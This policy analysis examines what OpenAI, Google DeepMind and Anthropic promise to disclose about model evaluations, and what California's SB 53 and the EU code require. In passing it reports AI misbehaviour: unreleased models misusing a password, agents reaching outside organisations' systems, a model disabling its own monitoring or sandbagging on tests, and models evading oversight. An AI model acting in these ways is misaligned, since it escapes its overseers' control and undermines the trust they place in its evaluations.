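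OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying a model that has reached High. In the Safeguards Report, staff list the ways the deployment could lead to severe harm, match each with protections, and explain how well those protections work. They also assess the remaining risk and note important limitations in the evidence. For a model at Critical, OpenAI needs sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

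The Safety Advisory Group then recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or concludes that the safeguards are inadequate. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision. That person can accept the remaining risk and decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision. The leadership appoints the group's members to renewable one-year terms.

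Employees, but not members of the public, may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on very sensitive information. A different clause determines what the public learns.

### "Major deployments"

That clause is in section 5.2, where OpenAI promises to release information about its results "for major deployments". It does not define "major", and it does not name anyone to decide which deployments qualify. The information will include:

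- the scope of the testing
- capability evaluations for each tracked category
- the reasoning behind the decision to deploy
- any other facts about the model's development or capabilities that were decisive

If the model is beyond a High threshold, OpenAI will also publish information about its safeguards. The company may redact or summarize all of this "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety".

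This is firmer than Anthropic's promise of summaries at the time, because OpenAI committed to giving both results and reasons. But the list does not include disagreement within the Safety Advisory Group or a decision that a model needed no tests. It is also unclear whether OpenAI must say so if its leadership overrules the group, because OpenAI might not count that as part of its reasoning.

The right to summarize could also make the list much less useful, since OpenAI could leave out a model's scores if it thought this necessary to protect a trade secret. OpenAI has no duty to tell readers where it has left something out, although Anthropic now has one. Section 5.2 also sets no deadline.

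OpenAI made a clearer promise in its announcement of version 2, where it wrote that it would continue to publish its Preparedness findings "with each frontier model release", as it had for earlier models. This wording sets a time for publication and omits the word "major". But it appears in a blog post, and OpenAI can argue about which models are "frontier" just as it can about which deployments are "major".

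Section 5.2 requires OpenAI to publish only "information about" the results, not the Capabilities and Safeguards Reports themselves, which are written for the Safety Advisory Group. The Decoder nevertheless reported that OpenAI planned to release the reports with each new model.

Section 5.2's extra duty to describe safeguards applies if a model "is beyond a High threshold". OpenAI has acknowledged sometimes treating a model as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached a new threshold. On a literal reading, OpenAI could build the safeguards for such a model and have no duty to describe them. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework explicitly imposed the same duties in that situation as when a model was known to have reached a threshold.

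Version 2 contains one more promise of disclosure. If a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first publicly acknowledge the change, and it must share information to support its claim that its safeguards are still stronger than the competitor's.

### Four cases

To see the gap between the two clauses, suppose Heron 2's maker adopts OpenAI's framework and also makes a small update (Heron 2.1), a cheaper distilled version (Heron Mini), and an agent that works on the company's own code and is never for sale (Heron Agent).

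| Model | Must the company test it? | Does it promise to publish? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron 2, the new flagship | Yes | Yes | The leadership decides on release, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group |
| Heron 2.1, an incremental update | Only if it might reach a threshold that existing safeguards don't address, or improves unexpectedly | Only if the update is "major" | The group decides unclear cases on testing; nobody is named to decide what is "major" |
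| Heron Mini, a distilled model | Ordinarily not, if Heron 2 is below High | Only if the deployment is "major" | As for Heron 2.1 |
| Heron Agent, used only internally | Yes, if it is significant and substantially advances the frontier | Not clearly | The group decides unclear cases on testing, and the leadership decides on use |

The company plans to sell Heron 2, so it must test the model. Heron 2 is also a flagship, so its launch is a major deployment on any reasonable reading.

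For Heron 2.1, the company has to notice an unexpectedly large improvement before it runs the tests best suited to finding one, so it would have to rely on ordinary benchmarks or on what its staff happen to see. If Heron 2 was already High for cybersecurity, the existing Safeguards Report may cover the risks at that level. An update that breaks into 17 networks could then fall outside the general rule until it has a plausible chance of reaching Critical, and the public might never see that result.

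OpenAI has recently published more than this minimum. Its *Safety* news page lists an October 2026 update on the models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra system card for GPT-6.1 Terra. Section 5.2 does not clearly require either document, so OpenAI could stop publishing such documents without breaking that promise.

Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. OpenAI says in a footnote that a model distilled from one below High will not ordinarily need additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have increased significantly. This is sensible, since the copy is usually weaker than the original, but it makes Heron Mini's treatment depend on the determination about Heron 2. If OpenAI wrongly placed Heron 2 just below High, it would probably repeat the mistake with Heron Mini, and there would be no new test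 results to show the error.

Models distilled from a High model fall under the general rule, not the footnote, and the original model's Safeguards Report may already address their risks.

The requirements for testing and publication differ most clearly for Heron Agent. Section 3.2 explicitly includes significant agents that only the company's own staff use, so the company would test Heron Agent before putting it to work and send a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group. If the agent were High for cybersecurity and in large-scale use, the company would also need safeguards against the agent itself causing harm. The company could do all this without telling the public anything.

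Section 5.2 arguably does apply to an agent used only inside OpenAI. The framework elsewhere uses the word "deployment" for internal use, and an agent that works throughout the company could count as a major deployment. OpenAI also says it publishes so that the public knows what frontier AI can do, and a company's strongest internal system may be the best evidence of that. But the announcement mentions only releases, and outsiders can't ask for an agent's results if they don't know it exists. OpenAI has since disclosed some findings about unreleased models, including Astra, but section 5.2 did not clearly require it to.

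The case for giving attention to an internal model that is not an agent is even weaker, because OpenAI's examples do not include one. The company would test such a model during development if its forecasts suggested that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a second framework to explain how it meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including where it goes beyond the law.

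The new framework has a much lower bar for serious harm, covering risks that include a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It also covers a wider range of dangers: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over a model. Manipulation returned a year after OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, but without the old ratings. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Readers may therefore find no rating for a new model that they can compare with o1's medium rating for persuasion.

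The framework covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally. It covers internal models only "in some cases", and only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Heron Agent might qualify because it could disable its own monitoring, but its ability to help someone design a pathogen would not qualify it.

For each covered model, OpenAI documents its risk assessment and safety measures in a Safety and Security Model Report. California's law calls the equivalent document a transparency report. The company also publishes details "in system cards or in other reporting when a model launches". This is a significant improvement on section 5.2 because it ties publication to the launch and applies even when a deployment is not "major". OpenAI still chooses which details to include.

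For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI also says it will carry out a new assessment and update the Model Report "as appropriate" if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Those grounds could include further training, a riskier use of the model or a serious incident.

In addition, every six months OpenAI will determine whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary in any of these situations:

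- the model's capabilities have not materially changed
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code

OpenAI only has to decide within six months whether an update is needed, whereas Anthropic must publish a new Risk Report in that time. OpenAI does not promise to announce its decision. Its exception for an upcoming release also depends on the planned release, not the actual one. If the new model is planned for three weeks after the decision is due, OpenAI can skip the update on the old model, even if the launch then slips by several months.

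Between full assessments, OpenAI "may from time to time" run what it calls lighter-touch evaluations, such as when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risks have changed. It uses them to find out whether the model needs more protections or its report needs an update. OpenAI does not mention publishing the results.

This means that a triggered test can go unreported. Suppose the company retrains Heron 2 slightly, runs a quick evaluation, and finds that the model now breaks into 15 networks instead of 14. It concludes that the change is immaterial and doesn't update the report. That may well be the right conclusion, but nobody outside the company would learn that it had run a test or reached a conclusion. The framework's most precise publication deadline is for changes to the framework itself. OpenAI will publish a log of material changes, with reasons, within 30 days.

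### The unfinished rewrite

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would change the Preparedness Framework. The immediate causes were a security incident involving its models and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described the plan as a rewrite. OpenAI's own statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), was vaguer, saying that the company would "evolve" the framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment.

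That statement gave no date for the new version and no terms for disclosure. OpenAI came closest to a disclosure commitment when it wrote that it intended to involve outside organizations and "share more of what we learn as our approach develops". "Intend" is weaker than the "will" in section 5.2, and OpenAI could share lessons without publishing test results.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version of its Preparedness Framework. On September 28, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". The practices involve preparing structured documents that argue it is safe to continue a training run, which OpenAI thinks every developer should have to do. The safety posts that OpenAI listed between October 7 and November 9 included a revised Model Spec, the document on how its models should behave,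 but no new Preparedness Framework.

Meanwhile, disclosure has grown in other ways. In September, OpenAI described six cases of unreleased models misbehaving and introduced a formal system for reporting such incidents, according to Kanchwala in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. But readers can infer little about how close a model is to a capability threshold from a report that it misused a password during training.

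According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

If OpenAI requires a safety document before it continues a major training run, it will produce a new kind of evidence about models that no customer has used. A publication clause limited to "major deployments" would not clearly cover that evidence, so the rewrite would need a new publication clause.

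In version 2 of its framework, dated April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. It had not done so when it classified Astra as Critical on September 1, so version 2 still applied. That version does not require OpenAI to publish more about a Critical model than about a High one.

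## What does Google DeepMind promise to disclose, and to whom?

Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Google does not promise in its framework to publish anything about its test results. The single disclosure clause in version 3.1 of the framework, dated April 17, 2026, mainly concerns governments and applies only when a model is both very dangerous and inadequately protected. Google does publish model cards and long safety reports, which go far beyond this clause.

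Version 3.1 appears to be the latest. Google DeepMind still listed it as the newest in late July 2026, and Google's October report on its Gemini 4 Argon model uses a type of threshold that 3.1 introduced.

### From a new version to a response plan

When Google updates a model, staff first do a "material capability change assessment". This typically happens at the end of a round of post-training, the later stage of training that refines a model's skills and behavior. Staff consider the model's origin and size, the kinds of data it handles, and its scores on general benchmarks. They may also run light versions of the dangerous-capability tests to confirm that it is still below the thresholds. They compare the model with the last version that had a full assessment, so a series of small improvements should eventually count as a large one.

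Under version 3.1 of the framework, even a large improvement in a model does not trigger a full assessment unless staff also think it could undermine their case for accepting the risk. In version 3.0, Google promised a further assessment whenever a new version of a model had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. It could skip steps if an earlier assessment was still appropriate, so the change may be smaller than it looks. But the decision now depends more explicitly on what Google believes about a model it has not yet fully tested.

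The full version is called a critical capability assessment. It centers on "early warning evaluations", tests based on specific ways a model could cause harm, such as helping with a cyberattack. Staff combine the results with expert opinion and other evidence to judge how close the model is to a Critical Capability Level (CCL), Google's term for its main capability thresholds. Since version 3.1, they also check for two Tracked Capability Levels, which mark a risk of "significant" but not "severe" harm. A model reaches the first if it creates a material risk of CBRN attacks on that smaller scale, and the second if it understands its own situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out its undermining human control.

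If a model reaches the alert threshold below a CCL, Google analyzes the risk and draws up a response plan. Most plans add protections. But if Google thinks the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the original threshold was too cautious, but a company could also do it to avoid a warning it doesn't want.

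Google does not promise to publish anything at any of these steps. If Heron 2's maker adopted this framework, it could find a material improvement, run the full assessment, see Heron 2 reach the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and write a response plan without having promised to make any of this public. Google also reviews at least once a year whether it is following the framework, but promises to show the results only to its own governance bodies.

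### The government clause

Section 5.2 applies if Google concludes that a model has reached a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Google then "aims to" share relevant information with "appropriate government authorities" where this will make frontier AI safer. The information may include the design and results of the evaluations and Google's plans to reduce the risk, subject to confidentiality, security and commercial considerations. Google does not name an authority or set a deadline.

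Because the clause applies only to "unmitigated" risks, it will matter mainly for unreleased models and for released ones whose protections later fail, provided Google follows its own rules. Under version 3.1, Google can release a model that has reached a CCL only after an internal body decides that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google is unlikely to say that a model it has just approved poses an unmitigated risk to the public.

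The clause does not cover several important events. Suppose Heron 2 reaches the CCL for cyberattacks and the company adds filters that it considers sufficient. The company would then regard the risk as mitigated, so the clause would not commit it to telling any government. But a company can be wrong that a risk is mitigated, as Anthropic was when its biological weapons filters were accidentally off for some users.

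The clause also does not apply if Heron 2 reaches only the alert threshold, although this is when a government would have the most time to prepare. It omits Tracked Capability Levels, which Google added without changing its wording on disclosure, and it does not cover a decision that Heron 2.1 is too similar to Heron 2 to need a new assessment.

Google has a good reason not to send governments the details of every alert, since many alerts will concern models that are not yet dangerous. But it has voluntarily announced that a model had reached a threshold, and it could promise to do so in future. Some laws also require reports to governments, regardless of the framework.

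### How the wording changed

Google has revised its testing rules in every version of the framework, but its disclosure clause has barely changed since February 2025.

| Version | When Google tests | What it says about disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Aims to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress | Is "exploring internal policies" on alerting "relevant stakeholder bodies" |
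| 2.0 (February 2025) | Intends to test its most powerful models regularly, and any that might show an exceptional increase in capabilities | Aims to inform governments of an unmitigated, material risk where this will help "the development of safe AI" |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | At the first external deployment, and again after a material improvement | The same, where this will help the "safety of frontier AI" |
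| 3.1 (April 2026) | Before the first external deployment, with an exception for low-risk ones, and again if an improvement could undermine the case for accepting the risk | The same as 3.0 |

In version 1.0, Google made no promise but was considering notifying outside bodies when a model reached an "evaluation threshold", the forerunner of today's alert threshold, and in some cases telling them how it had reduced the risk and how well that had worked. Version 2.0 made notification a stated aim but narrowed it to models that had reached a CCL and still posed an unmitigated risk. Version 3.1 changed only the spelling of "organisations" in version 3.0's clause.

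Google has also become vaguer about who makes the decisions. Version 2.0 named three internal councils that might approve response plans, including the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council. Version 3.1's new governance section names none. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI researcher called the update an improvement overall, mainly because of the new Tracked Capability Levels and stricter security, but found the governance section thin because it does not explain who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree. The researcher also noted that version 3.1 was the first to appear without a press release. Google instead added an update notice to the announcement of version 3.0 by Flynn, King and Dragan (2025).

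### What Google publishes anyway

On its frontier safety page, Google DeepMind says its safety reports contain "the full results from our evaluations and mitigation plans" and its model cards contain summaries. This statement describes what Google has published but doesn't promise the same for its next model.

Google has been clearer about the purpose of model cards than about their timing. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says that cards are "intended to provide essential information", including a model's limitations and safety performance, and that Google may update them "from time-to-time". The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated April 16, 2025, says roughly when fuller reports would appear. Google would publish one detailed technical report for each family of models, and the next would come after the 2.5 series became generally available. Fortune (2025) reported that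 the public had already been using Gemini 2.5 Pro since late March, at first without a model card. A spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion that Google had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

Under this timetable, Google can postpone the deadline for the detailed report by labeling a model a "preview", even if the model is already in wide use.

#### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

The best example of Google exceeding its promise is its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 1, 2025). Deep Think was a version of Gemini 2.5 that worked on several possible answers at once. Besides reporting how the model performed, Google explained that it had run the full set of evaluations because the model was exceptionally different from the Gemini 2.5 Pro models it had already tested.

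Google disclosed that Deep Think had enough technical knowledge to reach the alert threshold for CBRN weapons. Google said it needed more study to decide whether the model had also reached the CCL. In the meantime, it added protections, including measures to stop the model from giving dangerous answers, monitoring for serious misuse, and limits on abusive accounts. Google withheld details of the attack scenarios it had used in testing, to prevent misuse. It described its argument that the protections were adequate as an "internal safety case".

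The card also included scores. In cybersecurity, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached the alert threshold, Deep Think solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges on one of Google's benchmarks. Google ran its capability tests without the new protections, so the results show what someone might get from the model if those protections failed.

Version 2.0 of the framework, which applied at the time, did not call for any of this. Google had not concluded that Deep Think had reached a CCL and believed it had dealt with the risk, so even the government clause did not apply.

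#### Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google's separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published in November 2025, concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any CCL but had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. The model solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the older version of the benchmark, but none of the 13 in a newer version from start to finish. Just over three months earlier, Google had reached the same formal conclusion about a model that solved 4 hard challenges. Without the scores, readers would not have known how much had changed.

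Google also wrote in the report that, after further analysis, it had concluded that Deep Think had not reached the CCL for CBRN weapons. People who read only the Deep Think card would not learn this. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index still gave August 1, 2025, as the date of the card's latest version.

Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold for CBRN weapons, although it did better than Deep Think on some biology tests. Google had since changed its method. The CCL in version 2.0 depended on whether a model could significantly help someone with few resources cause mass casualties, while in version 3.0 it depends on how much additional severe harm Google expects from a model's help in particular scenarios. Google considers this closer to real-world risk and disclosed the change in the report. Experts who tested Gemini 3 Pro for Google found that it mostly saved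 people time and rarely gave them enough detail to act on. Even so, the result shows that a model can fall below a threshold because the company has redefined it.

Google also disclosed that it chose not to repeat its tests in full on the final version of Gemini 3 Pro. It judged that this version was not materially different from the slightly earlier one it had evaluated, and ran a few extra CBRN tests as a precaution. It also said that when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it gives the model a special designation and adds protections accordingly. Section 5.2 does not clearly cover such a model, because that section applies only when Google concludes that a model has reached a CCL.

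Gemini 3.1 Pro followed in February 2026. Its card again reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the CCL, and that protections were in place, according to a summary in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

#### Gemini 4 Argon

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) is more than 90 pages long and covers much more than whether the model reached a threshold. It assesses Argon separately against the CCLs and the new Tracked Capability Levels, and includes sections on tests by independent outsiders. Google also examined how well its safeguards withstood attempts to bypass them, and whether Argon recognized that it was being tested and deliberately did badly.

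A section on AI research reports that Google found no significant acceleration of the research process as a whole. Some parts were becoming automated, but people were still involved. These findings help readers judge how close Google is to its CCLs for AI research, one of which depends on whether a model has substantially accelerated progress. Section 5.2 did not require Google to publish any of this.

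The report's new title resembles that of OpenAI's "Safety and Security Model Report," which the company prepares to comply with the EU's code of practice. Legal requirements may therefore be starting to shape a document that began as Google's own practice.

### Publishing without promising to

Google's practice has some advantages over a written commitment. Google has published test scores, alerts, an unresolved question and a decision not to repeat tests, all without promising to in its framework, while OpenAI promises to publish its results for major deployments but may summarize them heavily. Written commitments can also be dropped, as Anthropic's promise to publish a summary with every deployment was in February 2026.

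But Anthropic had to publish a new numbered version of its policy to drop that promise, so critics could compare it with the old one and object. Google could stop reporting alerts, starting with its next model, without changing its framework.

Google has already removed one promise with little notice. The Gemini 2.5 Pro card of April 16, 2025, said that Google would publish additional reports on dangerous-capability evaluations "at regular cadences, including one coming soon". Google removed that sentence from the introduction when it updated the card on May 9. It has since published reports of this kind, so it may just have decided not to commit to a schedule. But a promise in a model card offers little protection if the company can delete it in a routine update. The GovAI researcher suggested that Google follow Anthropic in committing to regular Risk Reports.

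A missing document also means less when the company never promised to publish it. Google announced Argon on September 30, 2026, in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), and offered it to cybersecurity defenders first, according to *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026). The model card is dated October 13, the same day as the post *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

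On October 28, Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon. It promised improvements in cybersecurity and again gave selected defenders access first (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). On November 10, it opened Carbon to businesses and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). But on November 23, Google DeepMind's index still had no separate card for Carbon.

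Google may have published Carbon's results elsewhere. It may also regard Carbon as a version of Argon that did not need a full new assessment, since its framework treats versions as the same model if they get their basic abilities mainly from the same initial training run. The White House commitments arguably require a report on a model this capable, but they do not set a deadline. The missing card therefore does not show that Google has broken a promise, and outsiders cannot tell from the framework whether Google will still publish a card.

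## Which laws require evaluation results to be reported, and to whom?

Google does not promise in its framework to publish test results, but since January 1, 2026, California law has required large developers to publish at least a summary of them when they release a new frontier model. The European Union requires developers to send a much more detailed report to a regulator, but the public may see only an outline of it. Laws modeled on California's will take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027, and Illinois will also require yearly audits starting in 2028.

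### California's SB 53

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. An earlier version of the bill set that threshold at $100 million and would have required independent audits from 2030. Lawmakers dropped both provisions to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

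The disclosure rules are in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large developer must publish a transparency report before, or at the same time as, it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Besides basic facts such as the model's intended uses, the report must summarize:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that the developer conducted under its own framework
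- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators were involved
- the other steps the developer took to follow its framework for that model

Smaller frontier developers owe only the basic facts. A system card or model card with the required information counts as a transparency report.

These rules close several gaps in the voluntary promises. Heron 2's maker could not wait until six weeks after launch to publish its card, and it would owe a report even if it had determined that the model fell short of every threshold. Calling the model a "preview" would not delay the deadline either, because a model counts as deployed as soon as its developer makes it available to a third party for use. The exception is when the third party gets the model mainly to develop or evaluate it. Early-access customers who use a model for their own work hardly fit that exception, though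 a company might claim that they do.

The law is much weaker on what a report must contain. California does not define a "summary", so Heron 2's maker could perhaps omit the 14 out of 20 result and write that it had tested for cyberattacks and found the risk low. Lawmakers encouraged developers to match the industry's best practice but did not require it. The law also doesn't prescribe any tests. Each developer explains in its framework how it decides whether a model has been "substantially modified", so the maker of Heron 2.1 would largely decide for itself whether that update needs a report.

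The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the duty further. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A test in which Heron 2 breaks into networks by itself is clearly relevant to this definition. Google, for example, also tests how much a model helps a human hacker, but a test of that kind arguably isn't relevant.

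A developer may redact a published document only where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. These limits are stricter than those in Anthropic's policy, which has an open-ended list of reasons for redaction. But the duty to explain covers only redactions, so a developer can leave a score out of a summary without giving a reason.

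#### Models used inside the company

Under SB 53, giving a model only to the company's own staff does not count as deploying it, so Heron Agent would not need a transparency report. But a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer tells the office in writing that it will follow another "reasonable schedule".

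The public cannot get these summaries through a public-records request, and the office must limit access to staff with a specific need to see them. From January 2027, the office will give the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymized information about safety incidents, but not test results. Developers must report such incidents to the state within 15 days. A model deceiving its developer can count as an incident, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke deception.

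#### False statements and penalties

SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and bans large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, including failing to publish a required document. Only the state's attorney general can sue. $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and negligible for Google.

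### How a promise becomes a legal duty

A large developer in California must publish a framework and also "implement" and "comply with" it. The penalty for failing to follow the framework is the same as for failing to publish it. A commitment that a company wrote voluntarily can therefore become a legal duty.

A specific promise about testing is more useful than a vague one, but it exposes the company to more legal risk. For example, Heron 2's maker might write, "We will run three rounds of cyberattack tests before every release." If it then released Heron 2 after one round, the attorney general could seek a penalty without proving that the model was dangerous or that anyone was harmed. If the company had instead written, "We aim to test our models thoroughly," the attorney general would have almost nothing to enforce.

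So the law does reward vague promises, though it sets some limits on them. A framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, the use of outside evaluators, and risks from internal use. The summary of test results is due at release however the framework is worded. If a company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days, so critics can see when it weakens a commitment, for example by replacing "will" with "aims to".

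A company only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, which it can do without giving a number or a deadline. It also has 30 days after changing a rule to explain the change, so it could loosen a rule and release a model under the looser version before explaining why.

It is also unclear which document SB 53 makes binding. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to explain how it meets the law, and Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the same purpose in December 2025. If only these documents count, a company can keep its more ambitious promises in another policy and break them without a penalty for noncompliance. But SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the attorney general could argue that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible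 Scaling Policy fits that definition. A company that falsely claimed to be following such a policy could also violate the law's ban on misleading statements.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over this rule began about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first model to be rated High for cybersecurity under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework, and therefore the law (Nolan, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, 2026).

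According to the Midas Project, the framework required special safeguards for any model with that rating, to stop the model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group argued that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It explained in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that it needed the safeguards only for models that combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this autonomy, but concluded from indirect tests and the judgment of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it.

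The Midas Project countered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that, even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

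OpenAI's defense depends on its own rule being vague, but that might not protect it in court. The good-faith exception covers statements, not failures to follow the framework, so OpenAI would still have to persuade a judge that it read the rule correctly. It also clarified the rule in a system card. If that clarification materially changed the rule, OpenAI had to publish an amended framework and a justification within 30 days.

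The complaint was possible because OpenAI had published both the High rating and its reason for not adding the safeguards, which let outsiders compare its decision with the framework. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. Johnston said a company has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, follow it, and be honest about it.

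### The European Union's Model Report

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, providers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and tampering.

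The details are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drew up its safety chapter, which the European Commission describes as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that the code is voluntary and that companies may show they comply with the EU AI Act in other ways. Following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

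Unlike SB 53, the code requires a signatory to describe and justify in its framework the "trigger points" at which it will run lighter evaluations. The signatory can define these points by, for example, time, training compute, stage of development or user access. It must carry out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market, and again if something materially undermines its case for accepting the risk. It must also give the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it.

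The Safety and Security Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market. In the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, its required contents include:

- all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, with the methods, tasks and scoring
- at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- a detailed justification for accepting the risk, including the safety margin and the conditions under which the justification would fail
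- an account of how the company decided to proceed, and whether outsiders influenced the decision
- any available reports from independent evaluators, or a justification for not using any

The AI Office would therefore learn that Heron 2 broke into 14 of 20 networks, what tools it had, and why its maker thought 14 was acceptable. The office could read records of some of the attempts and ask for more. But the code does not explicitly require the company to report that two of its testers disagreed with the determination.

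The company may redact its report only if national security law requires it to. It can deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith, but it must then immediately send an interim version that gives its reasons for proceeding. This version need not include the full evaluation results, so customers could be using Heron 2 for up to three weeks before even the AI Office sees its scores.

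Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. The exceptions resemble those in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, but the code lets a company skip an update only if the model's capabilities have not changed at all, while OpenAI's framework also allows this if the change is immaterial.

The public is entitled to much less than the AI Office. Under Measure 10.2 of the code, signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only if and to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information, and they need not publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. A company could argue that publication is unnecessary because the AI Office already has the full report. Under Article 78 of the act, the office must treat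 what it receives as confidential.

A regulator receives far more evidence under EU law than under California law, but the public has a weaker right to see any of it. A company that sells the same model in both places must comply with both laws, so Europeans can at least read the summary that California requires.

### The AI Office's first inquiries

The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. For models already on the market when the rules took effect, enforcement begins in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

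By mid-October 2026, the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about agents that had gained access to outside organizations' systems that summer. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the requests addressed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The office had judged the companies' voluntary public disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report.

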